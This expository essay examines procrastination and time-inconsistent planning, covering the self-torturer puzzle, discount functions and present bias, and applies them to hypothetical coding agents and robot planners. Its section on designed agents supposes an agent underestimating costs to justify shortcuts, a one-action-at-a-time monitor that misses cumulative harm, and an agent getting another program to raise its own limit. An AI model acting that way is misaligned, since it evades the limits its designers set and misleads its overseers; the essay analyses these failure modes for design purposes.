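White objects that Quinn's answer covers only people who have made a plan. Someone who never makes one, and trusts himself to stop before the pain gets too bad, can go all the way to setting 1000 without breaking any rule about changing plans. A defender of Quinn might say that this person's mistake was failing to plan. White disagrees, because someone else could also fail to plan but stop in good time, and so avoid the irrationality that matters.

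White objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't explain when their permissions apply. Suppose a nuclear power plant near a philosopher's office starts leaking radiation, and the authorities advise people to leave for a few weeks. Staying would probably shorten her life considerably. She is writing an article with a distant deadline, and could easily continue at home. Writing at her desk serves one of her vague projects, but it would be absurd for her to stay. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that their permissions have limits. For example, a person may not go on typing when a loved one needs rescuing from a burning building.

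A natural limit is that a person should take an option that greatly helps one project if the alternative makes no appreciable difference to any project. Under this rule, the philosopher should leave her office, but the self-torturer should also take every $10,000, because refusing a single advance makes no appreciable difference to his pain.

White proposes that the self-torturer should choose as if he had made a sensible plan at the start. He may advance only if that step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at setting 0. At setting 400, no higher setting in the fifty-step series is at least as good as all the lower ones, so no reasonable plan would have gone further. He should stop there even if he never made a plan. But someone whose only options from the start were 400 and 401 may choose 401.

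White generalizes this into the Hypothetical-Plan Rule. It applies when a person could have planned for her present situation earlier, knew or should have known that some of the possible plans were unreasonable, and has since met no relevant change that she could not have foreseen. She should then avoid any action that only an unreasonable plan would have included, provided that she can still follow a reasonable plan. In most everyday choices, such as whether to make coffee before walking the dog, the rule gives the same result as considering only the present options.

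The rule seems to commit the sunk-cost fallacy, since it requires the self-torturer to consider settings he has already passed and money he already has. White defends it with the example of a man who promises to buy milk on his way home. If the nearby shop happens to close early, he doesn't have to go out of his way to another one, but he does if it closes while he is having a beer with friends, even though having the beer wasn't wrong. He has to be able to justify the whole evening, and a plan to go to the pub and then come home without milk would have been a plan to break his promise. Similarly, a self-torturer who moves from 399 to 400 completes a move from 0 to 400, and he has to justify that longer move.

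Portmore doubts that this fits with Quinn's assumption that rationality is only a matter of serving a person's actual preferences. A self-torturer at 900 may not care whether the next step would have fitted into a sensible plan, so it is unclear why that should affect what he ought to do.

The rule is also weaker for someone who has already gone too far, because he has no reasonable plan left. White suggests asking which of the remaining plans would have been least unreasonable at the start, but admits that he can't tell whether planning to stop at 998 would have been more or less unreasonable than planning to stop at 999.

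The database migration is easier, because its plans can be ranked by the total hours they take, 10 + n. An agent that has already delayed five times for no good reason can no longer follow the best plan, but it should start now because that wastes the fewest hours of any plan it has left.

### Keeping a resolution

Portmore accepts that moving to 401 would satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better than staying at 400, but he denies that the self-torturer therefore ought to move. In his view, nobody ought to do something that they can do only by responding badly to their reasons. Suppose daily vitamins do make people live longer and a man would benefit from believing this, but he could come to believe it only by mistaking a correlation for a cause. It would be good if he had the belief, but Portmore says he ought not to form it.

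Suppose the self-torturer has resolved to stop at 400. He could reach 401 only by knocking the dial accidentally, which he can't choose to do, or by reconsidering his resolution because he wants another $10,000. He made the resolution to resist that temptation. Portmore holds that if a person had good grounds for a resolution, such a temptation is never a good reason to reconsider it unless something relevant has changed. So it cannot be true that the self-torturer ought to advance.

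Portmore argues that the self-torturer needs a resolution only when advancing without one would risk taking him past every good stopping point. He must then choose a setting that he definitely prefers to both 0 and 1000, and resolve to stop there. In reply to White's case of the man who never plans and ends up at 1000, Portmore says the man went wrong every time he advanced after he should have made a resolution. Someone who had only a vague plan but stopped in time did nothing wrong.

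If a self-torturer has resolved to stop at 300 when 400 would also have been reasonable, White's rule lets him continue to 400, but Portmore's requires him to stop at 300.

Portmore's answer depends on his principle about resolutions, which he defends mainly by saying that it is intuitive. In an example he takes from Andreou, a woman books a yoga retreat for spring break, knowing that she will want to work on her dissertation instead. When the time comes, she considers the dissertation more important, and it seems reasonable for her to cancel. Portmore agrees, because her priorities have changed. If she still thought avoiding burnout was more important, he would say she should go.

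This deals with Andreou's example but is unlikely to persuade Tenenbaum and Raffman. They think that someone who planned to stop at 25 and stops at 26 may have responded perfectly well to her reasons.

### What a designed agent would need

In the shop's code, which the agent maintains, each copied block adds 10 seconds to every later change, so 180 blocks add 30 minutes. Suppose the user will accept at most 30 extra minutes. Each answer would require the agent to store something different.

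| Answer | What the agent stores | What a program can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping point chosen in advance | A limit of 180 copied blocks | Whether the count has reached 180 | Where to put the limit, and whether new information justifies moving it |
| Standard for the whole course | The instruction to keep the code maintainable | Very little | Whether the code is still maintainable, and when to stop copying |
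| Categories of outcome | A ranked list of labels, such as "acceptable" and "terrible" | Whether the extra time per change has passed 30 minutes | Whether 30 minutes is the right boundary for "acceptable" |
| Plan it should have made | A record of the code at the start and of what the agent could foresee | Whether the next shortcut fits a plan, if the costs are known | Which plans were reasonable, and which changes were foreseeable |
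| Resolution | A limit and the temptation it is meant to resist | Whether the agent has changed the limit | Whether it changed the limit because of that temptation |

The stored limit and the category check agree only if the estimate of 10 seconds is right. If each copied block adds 20 seconds, 90 blocks add 30 minutes. A check on the measured time would stop the agent at 90, while the limit would let it continue to 180. Quinn's rule allows the agent to revise the limit because the longer time per block is new information, but the agent first has to notice it. A count is still useful because it is hard to dispute. The extra time per change is harder to measure, and an agent that wants to take another shortcut might underestimate it.

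Neither number is exactly right, and a limit of 181 blocks would have worked just as well. This is a problem for a theory that has to explain why the 181st block would be irrational, but much less of one for a designer who only needs the agent to stop somewhere sensible. White similarly allows that plans may be good practical advice for the self-torturer, even though they don't explain what is wrong with going to 1000.

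If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a monitor that reviews one action at a time could approve every shortcut without making a mistake, and the code could still become unmaintainable. A person or another model would have to review the whole series from time to time and compare the code with its original state, since comparing it with the previous version would show a difference of only 10 seconds.

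White's rule is most useful when nobody has set a limit. At each session, the agent could ask whether a sensible plan made at the start would have included copying another block of code. It needs a record of the starting point to answer this, so an agent that carries nothing over between sessions cannot use the rule. Unlike the self-torturer, an agent that has gone too far can go back and tidy the code.

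A resolution of Portmore's kind leaves a loophole. Portmore concedes that if the self-torturer could take a pill that would make him reconsider his resolution or accidentally knock the dial, he should take it. Similarly, a coding agent could avoid raising its limit of 180 itself but get another program to raise it. A designer who wants the limit to hold would have to forbid that too.

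## Discounting that makes an agent revise its plans

The self-torturer's preferences stay the same throughout, and he goes wrong because they form a loop. An agent can also defer when its preferences at each moment contain no loop. Suppose a coding agent schedules the database migration for its third session. When that session comes, the agent prefers to wait until the fifth, although nothing unexpected has happened. Its preference changed because of how it discounts later costs and rewards.

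An agent is time-consistent if, when nothing unexpected happens, it later still prefers the plan it made earlier. An agent that rewrites its plan after an unexpected test failure may still be time-consistent. *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2017) leaves uncertainty out of its model because even a fully rational person revises her plans when she learns something new.

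### Four discount functions

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a model in which a person values a plan by multiplying each future reward by a weight and adding up the results. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a more general version, in which the weights can also change as the agent gets older. It discusses the four functions below, where n is the number of steps between the choice and the reward.

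| Discount function | Weight on a reward n steps away | Weights on steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, seen from step 1 | Weights on steps 2, 3 and 4, seen from step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | γⁿ | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 1 / (1 + κn) | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.33 |
| Fixed lifetime, m = 3 | 1 up to step m, then 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Constant horizon, H = 2 | 1 if n is less than H, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

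Geometric discounting reduces the weight on future reward by the same fraction at every step. It suits an agent that has a fixed chance of ceasing to exist at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then level off, and a larger κ makes them fall faster. An agent with a fixed lifetime weights all rewards equally up to a set date and ignores later ones. An agent with a constant horizon weights rewards equally over the next H steps, so its cutoff moves one step later with each step that passes.

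Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. With κ = 0.2 per day, the $100 is worth 14.3 at first and the $110 is worth 15.3. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth its full amount and the $110 only 91.7. A geometric discounter compares 100 with 110γ on both occasions, so its choice stays the same.

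### When plans survive

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguished two reasons a person might give a future pleasure a particular weight. He might care about drinking champagne next 26 September because the day is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. Only a weight based on distance can change as the date approaches.

Strotz proved that when the weight a person gives to a future date depends only on how far away it is, the person will keep to every plan only if the discounting is geometric. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years has not changed. Geometric discounting keeps that relative importance fixed for every pair of years. Strotz wrote that with other discount functions, people keep putting unpleasant tasks off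 until tomorrow, which he called the "mañana effect".

Lattimore and Hutter generalized this result to weights that can change in any way as the agent ages. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent, choosing at step k, gives to a reward at step t. Preferences are time-consistent exactly when, for each later step k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

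The weights at each later time must therefore be a constant multiple of the original weights on the same dates. In the table, the geometric weights on steps 2, 3 and 4 all grow by a factor of 1.11 when the agent moves from step 1 to step 2. The fixed-lifetime weights do not change. The hyperbolic weights grow by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.33, so step 2 gains importance relative to the steps after it. With the constant horizon, step 3 goes from zero to full weight.

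If the later weights are all the same positive multiple of the original ones, the plan that was best is still best. Doubling every weight, for example, doubles the value of every remaining plan, so their ranking doesn't change.

The proof in the other direction uses a choice between two rewards on different dates. Suppose the original weights on the dates are 0.8 and 0.6, and the rewards are 0.6 and 0.8. Both options then have a value of 0.48, so a slight increase in either reward decides the choice. If the agent is consistent, the same increase must decide the choice the same way later, which is possible only if the options still have equal value. The later weights must therefore also be in the ratio 4 to 3. This applies to every pair of dates, so all the weights must have changed by the same factor.

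Strotz's result follows as a special case, but the general theorem shows that consistent discounting need not be geometric. A fixed lifetime is consistent because its weights depend on the calendar date. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, chose it for their agent model partly for this reason. Drouhin proves a similar result in continuous time and points out that a person whose tastes change with age can still be consistent if they anticipate the change. More recently, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to any time-consistent weights that shrink faster than geometric ones.

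The database migration, which takes 10 hours of work plus 1 extra hour for each delay, shows what happens when the condition fails. For an agent that discounts hyperbolically with κ = 0.14 per session, the discounted workload is 10 hours if it starts now, 9.77 after one delay, 9.69 after two, and 9.70 after three. In the first session, the agent therefore schedules the migration for the third. In the second session, the same calculation leads it to reschedule for the fourth, and this repeats every session, so the migration always stays two sessions away.

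A geometric discounter with γ = 0.95 compares 10 hours now with 1 + 9.5 = 10.5 hours if it delays once, so it starts at once. With γ = 0.85, delaying once gives 1 + 8.5 = 9.5 hours, so the agent waits. It faces the same comparison in every later session, so its best plan is never to migrate, and it keeps to that plan. Time consistency prevents an agent from changing its mind but does not ensure that it starts promptly.

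### Always about to stop

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent gets no reward because it keeps changing its mind. At each step the agent can either stop and collect a single reward or continue and receive nothing. The reward for stopping at step t is t/(t + 1), so it is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3, and it approaches 1 as t grows.

An agent with a constant horizon of two steps can stop at step 1 for a reward of 1/2 or at step 2 for 2/3. It gives both rewards the same weight, so it continues, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2, it can stop for 2/3 or wait until step 3 for 3/4, so it continues again. The reward is always slightly larger one step later, so the agent never stops and receives nothing.

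The advantage of waiting soon becomes tiny. At step 10, the agent passes up 0.909 for the prospect of 0.917. Lengthening the horizon to 100 steps doesn't help, because the agent then always intends to stop 99 steps later. By contrast, an agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps waits until step 100 and collects 100/101, because it gives no weight to anything after that step.

A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 also waits, but not for long. Seen from step 1, its options have these values:

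| Delays before stopping | Reward | Weight | Value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.6075 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.729 | 0.5832 |

The agent plans to stop at step 3, after two delays. At that step, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting once more is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it stops as planned. The two delays are not procrastination, because the agent's own weights favour the larger reward and the agent collects it.

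### Weights that are nearly consistent

A computer rounds numbers, so even an agent meant to discount geometrically will have weights that are slightly off. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such small errors can't cause a disaster like the one in the two-step example. They measure the agent's regret as the value of its best original plan minus the value of what it actually does, both calculated with its original weights.

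Their theorem bounds this regret in terms of how much the weights change. The difference between the weights at two times is the sum of the absolute differences on each date still ahead. If the original plan has almost nothing left to gain after step t, the regret is at most that small remainder, plus the total change from each step to the next until t, plus the difference between the weights at step 1 and at step t. For example, if any two sets of weights differ by at most 0.0001, and nothing after step 100 matters, the regret is at most 0.01.

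For the agent with the two-step horizon, the theorem bounds the loss at 4. The agent loses the 2/3 it planned to collect, but it could never have lost more than 1, so the bound is too high to rule out any possible loss. The bound is this high because the agent's discount weights change so much from one step to the next.

The bound also grows with the number of steps. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case that nearly reaches it, in which the agent gives no weight to the present step and a small equal weight to each later one. The agent could leave its path and receive a steady stream of rewards, but the stream is always slightly better if it leaves one step later, so it keeps going until it has lost almost all the rewards. In such a case, an inconsistency that does little harm over ten steps can do serious harm over ten thousand.

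Many planning programs look only a fixed number of steps ahead to save computing time. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that this does little harm if the weights are otherwise consistent and the program looks far enough ahead. With γ = 0.9, the weights for all steps 100 or more away add up to less than 0.0003. In the stopping example, looking at just the present step and the next is enough. An agent that does this and gives the next step a weight of 0.9 continues at steps 1 and 2 and stops at step 3, just like the geometric agent with no cut-off. The agent that never stopped also looked at only two steps, but it weighted them equally.

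### A game between successive selves

The agent that never stops is naive, meaning it wrongly expects its later selves to follow its present plan. A sophisticated agent predicts its later changes of mind and plans around them. Strotz thought such a person could either bind himself to a plan in advance or choose the best plan that he will actually carry out. He called the second strategy consistent planning.

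Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game with one player for each step. Each player chooses the action at its step and values the resulting rewards using the agent's discount weights at that step.

In their first example, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately or continue. If it continues, it gets 1 immediately and then chooses between a quicker option that pays 3 at the second step and a slower one that pays 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. Its initial weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8, continuing to the slower option is worth 9, and continuing to the quicker one is worth 5. But at the second step, its weights on the last two rewards will be 3 and 1, and it will prefer the quicker option, then worth 9, to the slower one, then worth 6. A naive agent continues because it expects to choose the slower option, then chooses the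 quicker one and gets a total worth 5 by its initial weights. A sophisticated agent foresees this change and takes the 4.

A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player, at any point in the game, could do better by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such policy exists for every set of weights they consider, even when the game goes on forever. The example with rewards t/(t + 1) and the two-step horizon has exactly two. In one, the agent stops at any odd-numbered step it reaches, and in the other, at any even-numbered step.

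The steps alternate because the present self should wait if the next self will stop, and stop if the next self will wait. In the first case, waiting one step brings a slightly larger reward. In the second, the earliest possible reward after the present step lies beyond the present self's horizon. The odd-step policy stops at step 1 for a reward of 1/2, and the even-step policy stops at step 2 for a reward of 2/3.

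Either policy is far better than never stopping, but the selves have to follow the same one. The first self prefers the even-step policy and can wait at step 1, hoping the second self will stop. If the second self follows the odd-step policy, it also waits, and the reward comes at step 3, when it is worth nothing to the first self. Lattimore and Hutter say that theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to how players would choose between equilibria. They see this as another reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

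### A simulated procrastinator

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests several discount functions in a simulated agent that knows exactly how its environment works. At each step, the agent can take a reward of 4 or move along a path that gives no reward for five steps and 1,000 at the sixth. If it takes the 4, it goes back to the start of the path. In most experiments, the agent plans up to ten steps ahead by sampling 10,000 possible futures, takes one action, and then plans again.

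Over 200 steps, a short-sighted policy that always takes the small reward earns 792, while a far-sighted policy that always follows the path completes 33 trips and earns 33,000.

With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1.8, the agent made the same plan at every step, 0111111000, where 0 means taking the small reward and 1 means moving along the path. The plan ends in zeros only because a second trip would not fit into ten steps. The agent always intended to take one more small reward and then set out for the reward of 1,000. But it carried out only the first action of each plan, so it never left. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating".

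Only the agent's plans distinguish this procrastination from ordinary short-sightedness, because the earnings can be the same. With geometric discounting and γ at 0.4 or below, the agent also earned 792, but its plan was ten zeros. It never intended to follow the path, so it wasn't procrastinating.

The reported values of κ are unreliable. Lamont and colleagues write that the agent was short-sighted when κ was 1.8 or lower and far-sighted when it was higher. Their formula implies the opposite, because a larger κ gives distant rewards less weight. The formula also doesn't produce the reported plan at κ = 1.8. Setting out at once would be worth 1000/10 = 100, while taking the reward of 4 first would be worth 4 + 1000/11.8, or about 89, so the agent should set out at once.

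The formula does produce the reported plan at larger values of κ. At κ = 9, setting out at once is worth 21.7, waiting one step is worth 22.2, and waiting two steps is worth 20.0. An agent with these weights would always plan to leave at the next step. The experiment therefore illustrates a real effect of hyperbolic discounting but does not show which values of κ cause it. Hyperbolic discounting does not always have this effect, since only one of the eleven values that Lamont and colleagues tried led the agent to depart from its plans.

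Agents with geometric or power discounting showed no departures from their plans. In power discounting, the weights depend on the agent's age, and the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. The power-discounting agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to alternate, and finally followed the path every time, earning 15,412. The test for departures was fairly narrow, since it compared each action only with the plan from one step earlier.

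### Agents that plan with a moving horizon

Several current robot systems plan a fixed number of steps (H) ahead, carry out the first part of the plan, observe the result and plan again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control or model predictive control. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to control a robot arm with a world model, which predicts how the scene will change after each action. At each step, the robot searches for the sequence of H actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the finished task. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the same loop in two other systems, V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) reports that planners of this type minimize the distance to the goal over a finite horizon.

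RoboJEPA's planning rule gives weight only to the state H steps ahead. At the next step, all the weight moves one step later, so the rule violates Lattimore and Hutter's condition more sharply than a constant horizon does. Suppose the goal is three steps away and the horizon is five. The robot can waste its first step and still reach the goal on time. When it plans again, it again has five steps and can waste another. Strotz predicted that people who give the future more weight than the present would similarly save for a purchase but keep postponing it.

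The theorem doesn't mean that such a robot must defer. If it plans only one step ahead, it has no spare steps, so moving towards the goal is always best. Zholus and colleagues used one-step planning for their simplest tasks. The failures they describe on harder tasks include objects dropped and arms stuck behind obstacles when the robot used a small model. These look more like prediction errors than deferral.

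In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) found that controllers trained to reach the goal at the end of the plan would repeatedly approach the goal without arriving, because each new plan reset the deadline. They named this "horizon-reset procrastination". They also tested a standard search planner, which looked five blocks of actions ahead, on a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The planner succeeded 90% of the time when it carried out all five blocks of actions before planning again, but only 34% when it replanned after each one. Deferral would produce this pattern, although errors introduced by each new search could also contribute.

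The paper's remedy changes how the controller learns. In training, the goal is an image from a few steps later in a recorded run, so the recording shows how soon the controller could have reached it. The controller is penalized for its distance from the goal at that step and for its average distance over the rest of the plan. It therefore learns to reach the goal as early as the recording did and to stay there. When it replanned after every block, it succeeded in 94% of trials on the same task (98% according to the paper's abstract).

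Control theorists also have a remedy that leaves the moving horizon in place. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (Ding, Lazar and Belta, 2012) considers a robot that must visit certain places repeatedly while it collects changing rewards along the way. The program calculates how far the robot is from completing its next required visit, and accepts only plans that ensure this distance eventually falls. The robot can therefore take detours for rewards, but not forever. Ding and colleagues prove that it always fulfils its task if it has a finite number of possible states and its actions have predictable results. In the database migration, the number of tables still to move could serve as the distance.

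Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs also often search to a fixed depth, but they think this rarely causes serious inconsistency because few games reward waiting the way their example does.

A few language-model agents also use a moving horizon. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, built one called FLARE, which by default simulates three steps ahead, takes one step and then plans again. On simulated household tasks it succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a similar search that committed to a whole plan. Frequent replanning seems to have helped by letting the agent correct early mistakes. FLARE's remaining failures included looping and stopping before it reached a solution. A loop could be a form of deferral, but Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to limited exploration and poor control over when to stop. The theorem also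 doesn't apply directly to FLARE, because a language model scores whole simulated sequences by comparing them with one another, rather than adding up rewards with fixed weights.

This account of discounting applies even less directly to an ordinary coding agent. Wang and colleagues model agents that reason step by step as choosing whichever action looks best at the moment, without explicitly looking ahead. Such an agent may write a to-do list for a whole migration, but no part of its program assigns weights to the sessions. Its context window doesn't limit how far ahead it can plan. To show that it discounts inconsistently, a researcher would have to ask it to rank the same starting dates in several sessions, with no new information in between, and see whether the ranking changes.

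## How a small bias toward the present becomes a long delay

An agent with a present bias multiplies all costs after the present step by a single number, β, whereas a hyperbolic agent needs a separate weight for every future step. A β of 0.8 is enough to make the coding agent put off the database migration forever.

### Akerlof's rule

The parcel story comes from Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991). The economist Joseph Stiglitz had left a box of clothes with Akerlof in India, and Akerlof thought sending it would take a full day's work. Every morning for more than eight months he put it off, because his other plans for that day seemed pressing, while whatever he would have to give up a few days later seemed vague.

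Suppose a task takes c hours and each delay costs x hours. An agent that does the task now counts c hours. If it delays once and does the task at the next step, it counts x hours in full and the task at a discount, which makes x + βc. It therefore delays whenever x + βc is less than c, or

x < (1 − β)c.

*Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) applies this rule to an academic with reviews due on Friday. On Monday he looks up who has cited him and puts off the reviews until Tuesday. He then spends Tuesday on Instagram and Wednesday on Facebook, and by Friday he has spent c + 4x hours instead of c.

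In the migration, c is 10, x is 1 and β is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours. The workaround takes only one hour, so the agent delays. It counts 10 hours for starting now, 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 for delaying once, and 1 + 0.8 × 11 = 9.8 for delaying twice, so it plans to delay exactly once. The figures are the same in every later session, so it keeps delaying, and the total of 10 + n hours after n delays grows without limit.

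Any β below 0.9 has this effect, so a bias of little more than a tenth is enough. The threshold also rises with c, so the agent is more likely to put off a large job than a small one. The risk is greater when each delay adds little work. If each workaround took three hours, delaying once would count as 11 hours and the agent would start immediately.

The threshold also depends on whether a delay uses up time now or later. The agent does the workaround in the present session, so it counts that hour in full. If the delay instead took an hour of the user's time later, the agent would discount that hour too, and the threshold would rise to 2.5 hours.

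### Foreseeing the next delay

Akerlof was naive, because he expected to keep to each new plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* compares naive and sophisticated people with the same β. In the paper's example, someone with a β of 1/2 has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing them rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13.

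On the first Saturday, the naive person compares 3 with half of 5 and decides to write the report the following week. She then compares 5 with half of 8, and 8 with half of 13, and waits each time. She writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film.

The sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that she would wait on the third Saturday, because writing the report then would cost 8, while missing the last film counts as only 6.5. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean missing the last film, so she would rather write the report then, at a cost of 5. Knowing this, she watches the first film and writes the report a week late. Someone without the bias would have written it on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3.

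A sophisticated agent can apply the same reasoning to the migration. It counts starting now as 10 hours, starting next session as 9, starting two sessions from now as 9.8, and starting three sessions from now as 10.6. The agent therefore waits if it expects to start within the next two sessions, and otherwise starts now. As a result, it would start in every third session.

Without a deadline, three such patterns are possible, and the model does not determine which one the agent follows. In all three, the agent delays at most twice and spends at most 12 hours. A deadline determines the pattern. If the agent must start by session 20, it works back through sessions 17, 14, 11, 8 and 5, and finds that it will start in session 2. It then spends 11 hours in total, while a naive agent with the same deadline starts in session 20 and spends 29 hours.

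O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this contrast for tasks with immediate costs. If costs and rewards are limited in size, a sophisticated person's loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, but a naive person with β just below 1 can still suffer a severe loss, given enough opportunities to delay. The sophisticated person decides to delay once, knowing how long the delay will last, while the naive person makes a new decision to delay each time and expects it to be the last.

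Foresight can also make someone act too early. A student can write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss the sport on television at that time. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day. By missing the sport she loses 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday, so Saturday is best overall. With β at 1/2, a naive student writes the paper on Sunday. A sophisticated student foresees this delay and writes it on Friday, although the paper will be worse. Similarly, a sophisticated coding agent might migrate before the user has settled the layout of the new database, because it predicts that it might not do so later.

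### Plans as paths through a graph

Most long tasks involve more than a choice between doing everything now and waiting. Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a graph, in which each node is a state of progress and each arrow between nodes is a possible step that takes some effort. At every node, the agent evaluates each route to the goal by adding the effort of the first step to β times the effort of the remaining steps. It takes the first step of the route with the lowest total, then repeats the calculation from the new node.

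In their introductory example, β is 1/2 and three routes lead to the goal:

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Total as the agent counts it at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a and b | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Through c and d | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Through c and e | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent sets out for c, intending to continue through d. At c, the rest of that route counts as 8 + 4 = 12, while going through e counts as 2 + 8 = 10. The agent switches to e, and its full route totals 26, the highest of the three.

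The damage can be far greater if the task grows while the agent waits. Suppose the migration starts at 10 hours and becomes 20% longer with every session because the shop keeps adding data, and that waiting requires no workaround. An agent with β at 0.8 counts the migration in the next session as 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of what it would take now, so it waits. It makes the same comparison every session, and after twenty delays the migration takes about 383 hours.

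Kleinberg and Oren use this construction to show that the work the agent does, divided by the least work possible, can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. The agent keeps delaying only if the task grows by a factor of less than 1/β at each step, which is 1.25 here. If the migration grew by 30% per session, the agent would start at once, because doing it next session would count as 1.04 times the work of doing it now.

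The graph behind this example is what Kleinberg and Oren call a fan, a row of nodes in which each node leads to the next and also directly to the goal. They prove that every large graph with an exponential cost ratio contains a large fan. Finding it may require ignoring the direction of the arrows, deleting some nodes and merging connected groups of others into single nodes.

The proof tracks the lowest remaining cost to the goal as the agent moves. One step can raise this cost by a factor of at most 1/β, since otherwise the agent would have taken the lowest-cost route. A very large final cost therefore requires many increases. For each level of remaining cost, the proof takes the last node at that level on the agent's path. From that node, a lowest-cost route leads to the goal without meeting the agent's path again. These nodes form the row of the fan, and their routes to the goal form its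 other connections.

In a coding project, a fan is a long series of sessions, and in each one the agent could have finished the job by another route. A fan does not guarantee an exponential loss. The original migration is also a fan, but it never takes more than 10 hours once started, and each delay adds only one hour. Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues (2016), in *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias*, prove that if the least work needed to finish never rises above its starting value, an agent that takes n steps does at most n times the minimum work. Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2021), in *Present-Biased Optimization*, find the same limit for tasks such as choosing books that together cover a list of scientific concepts, where reading one book never makes the remaining list longer.

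### Giving up, and removing an option

So far the agent has had to finish the task. Kleinberg and Oren also consider an agent that earns a reward at the goal and may quit at any time. It multiplies the reward by β, even if the reward comes immediately after the last step. Suppose β is 1/2, the reward is 7, and the task has a first step that costs 1 and a second that costs 4. At the start, the agent values the reward at 3.5 and the total cost at 3, because it halves the cost of the second step, so it begins. After the first step, it counts the second step at its full cost of 4 but still values the reward at 3.5, so it quits.

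Their longer example describes a student on a three-week course who must complete two small projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16 on the same scale, and β is 1/2, so she counts the reward as 8.

1. In the first week, she does no project and plans to do one in each of the other two weeks. She counts this plan as 1 + (4 + 4)/2 = 5.
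2. In the second week, doing one project now and one later counts as 4 + 2 = 6. Leaving both for the last week counts as 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she leaves both.
3. In the third week, doing both projects costs 9, which is more than 8. She drops the course.

She has spent 2 units of effort on attending and receives nothing, although she could have finished with 9 units and received 16. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, she can no longer leave both until the third. In the second week she compares an effort of 6 with a reward of 8 and does the first project. In the third she compares 4 with 8 and does the other.

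Removing an option can never help a time-consistent agent, because it would have ignored any option that made its plan worse. It can help a present-biased agent. For example, an intermediate deadline can lead the agent to finish a task it would otherwise quit. The software around a coding agent could impose such a deadline by refusing new features until the agent has moved a certain number of tables.

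Removing everything except the intended route does not always work, though. Kleinberg and Oren describe a graph in which a naive agent would never start without an ambitious route available. It sets out planning to take that route, finds that it requires too much effort, and reaches the goal by an easier one. They compare the agent to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert violinist and ends up a contented amateur.

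Dividing a task into smaller steps can also help. Suppose a task requires 12 units of effort and brings a reward worth 16, and the agents' values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task is a single step, only the quarter of agents with β of at least 12/16 complete it. Under Kleinberg and Oren's formula, the best division into two steps is 4 units followed by 8, and half the agents then finish. The easier step comes first because the agent still has the rest of the work ahead of it. Every agent willing to take the first step is also willing to take the second, so none wastes effort by starting and then quitting.

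### The value of accurate foresight

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) extends the graph model to sophisticated agents. It proves that a sophisticated agent that must reach the goal never does more than 1/β times the minimum work, however large the graph. For the migration with β at 0.8, the limit is 12.5 hours, and the worst of the three patterns above takes 12.

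A sophisticated agent also never abandons a task it has started. If the student on the three-week course were sophisticated, she would finish without the teacher's rule. In the second week, she would see that leaving both projects for the last week would lead her to drop out, so she would do one then.

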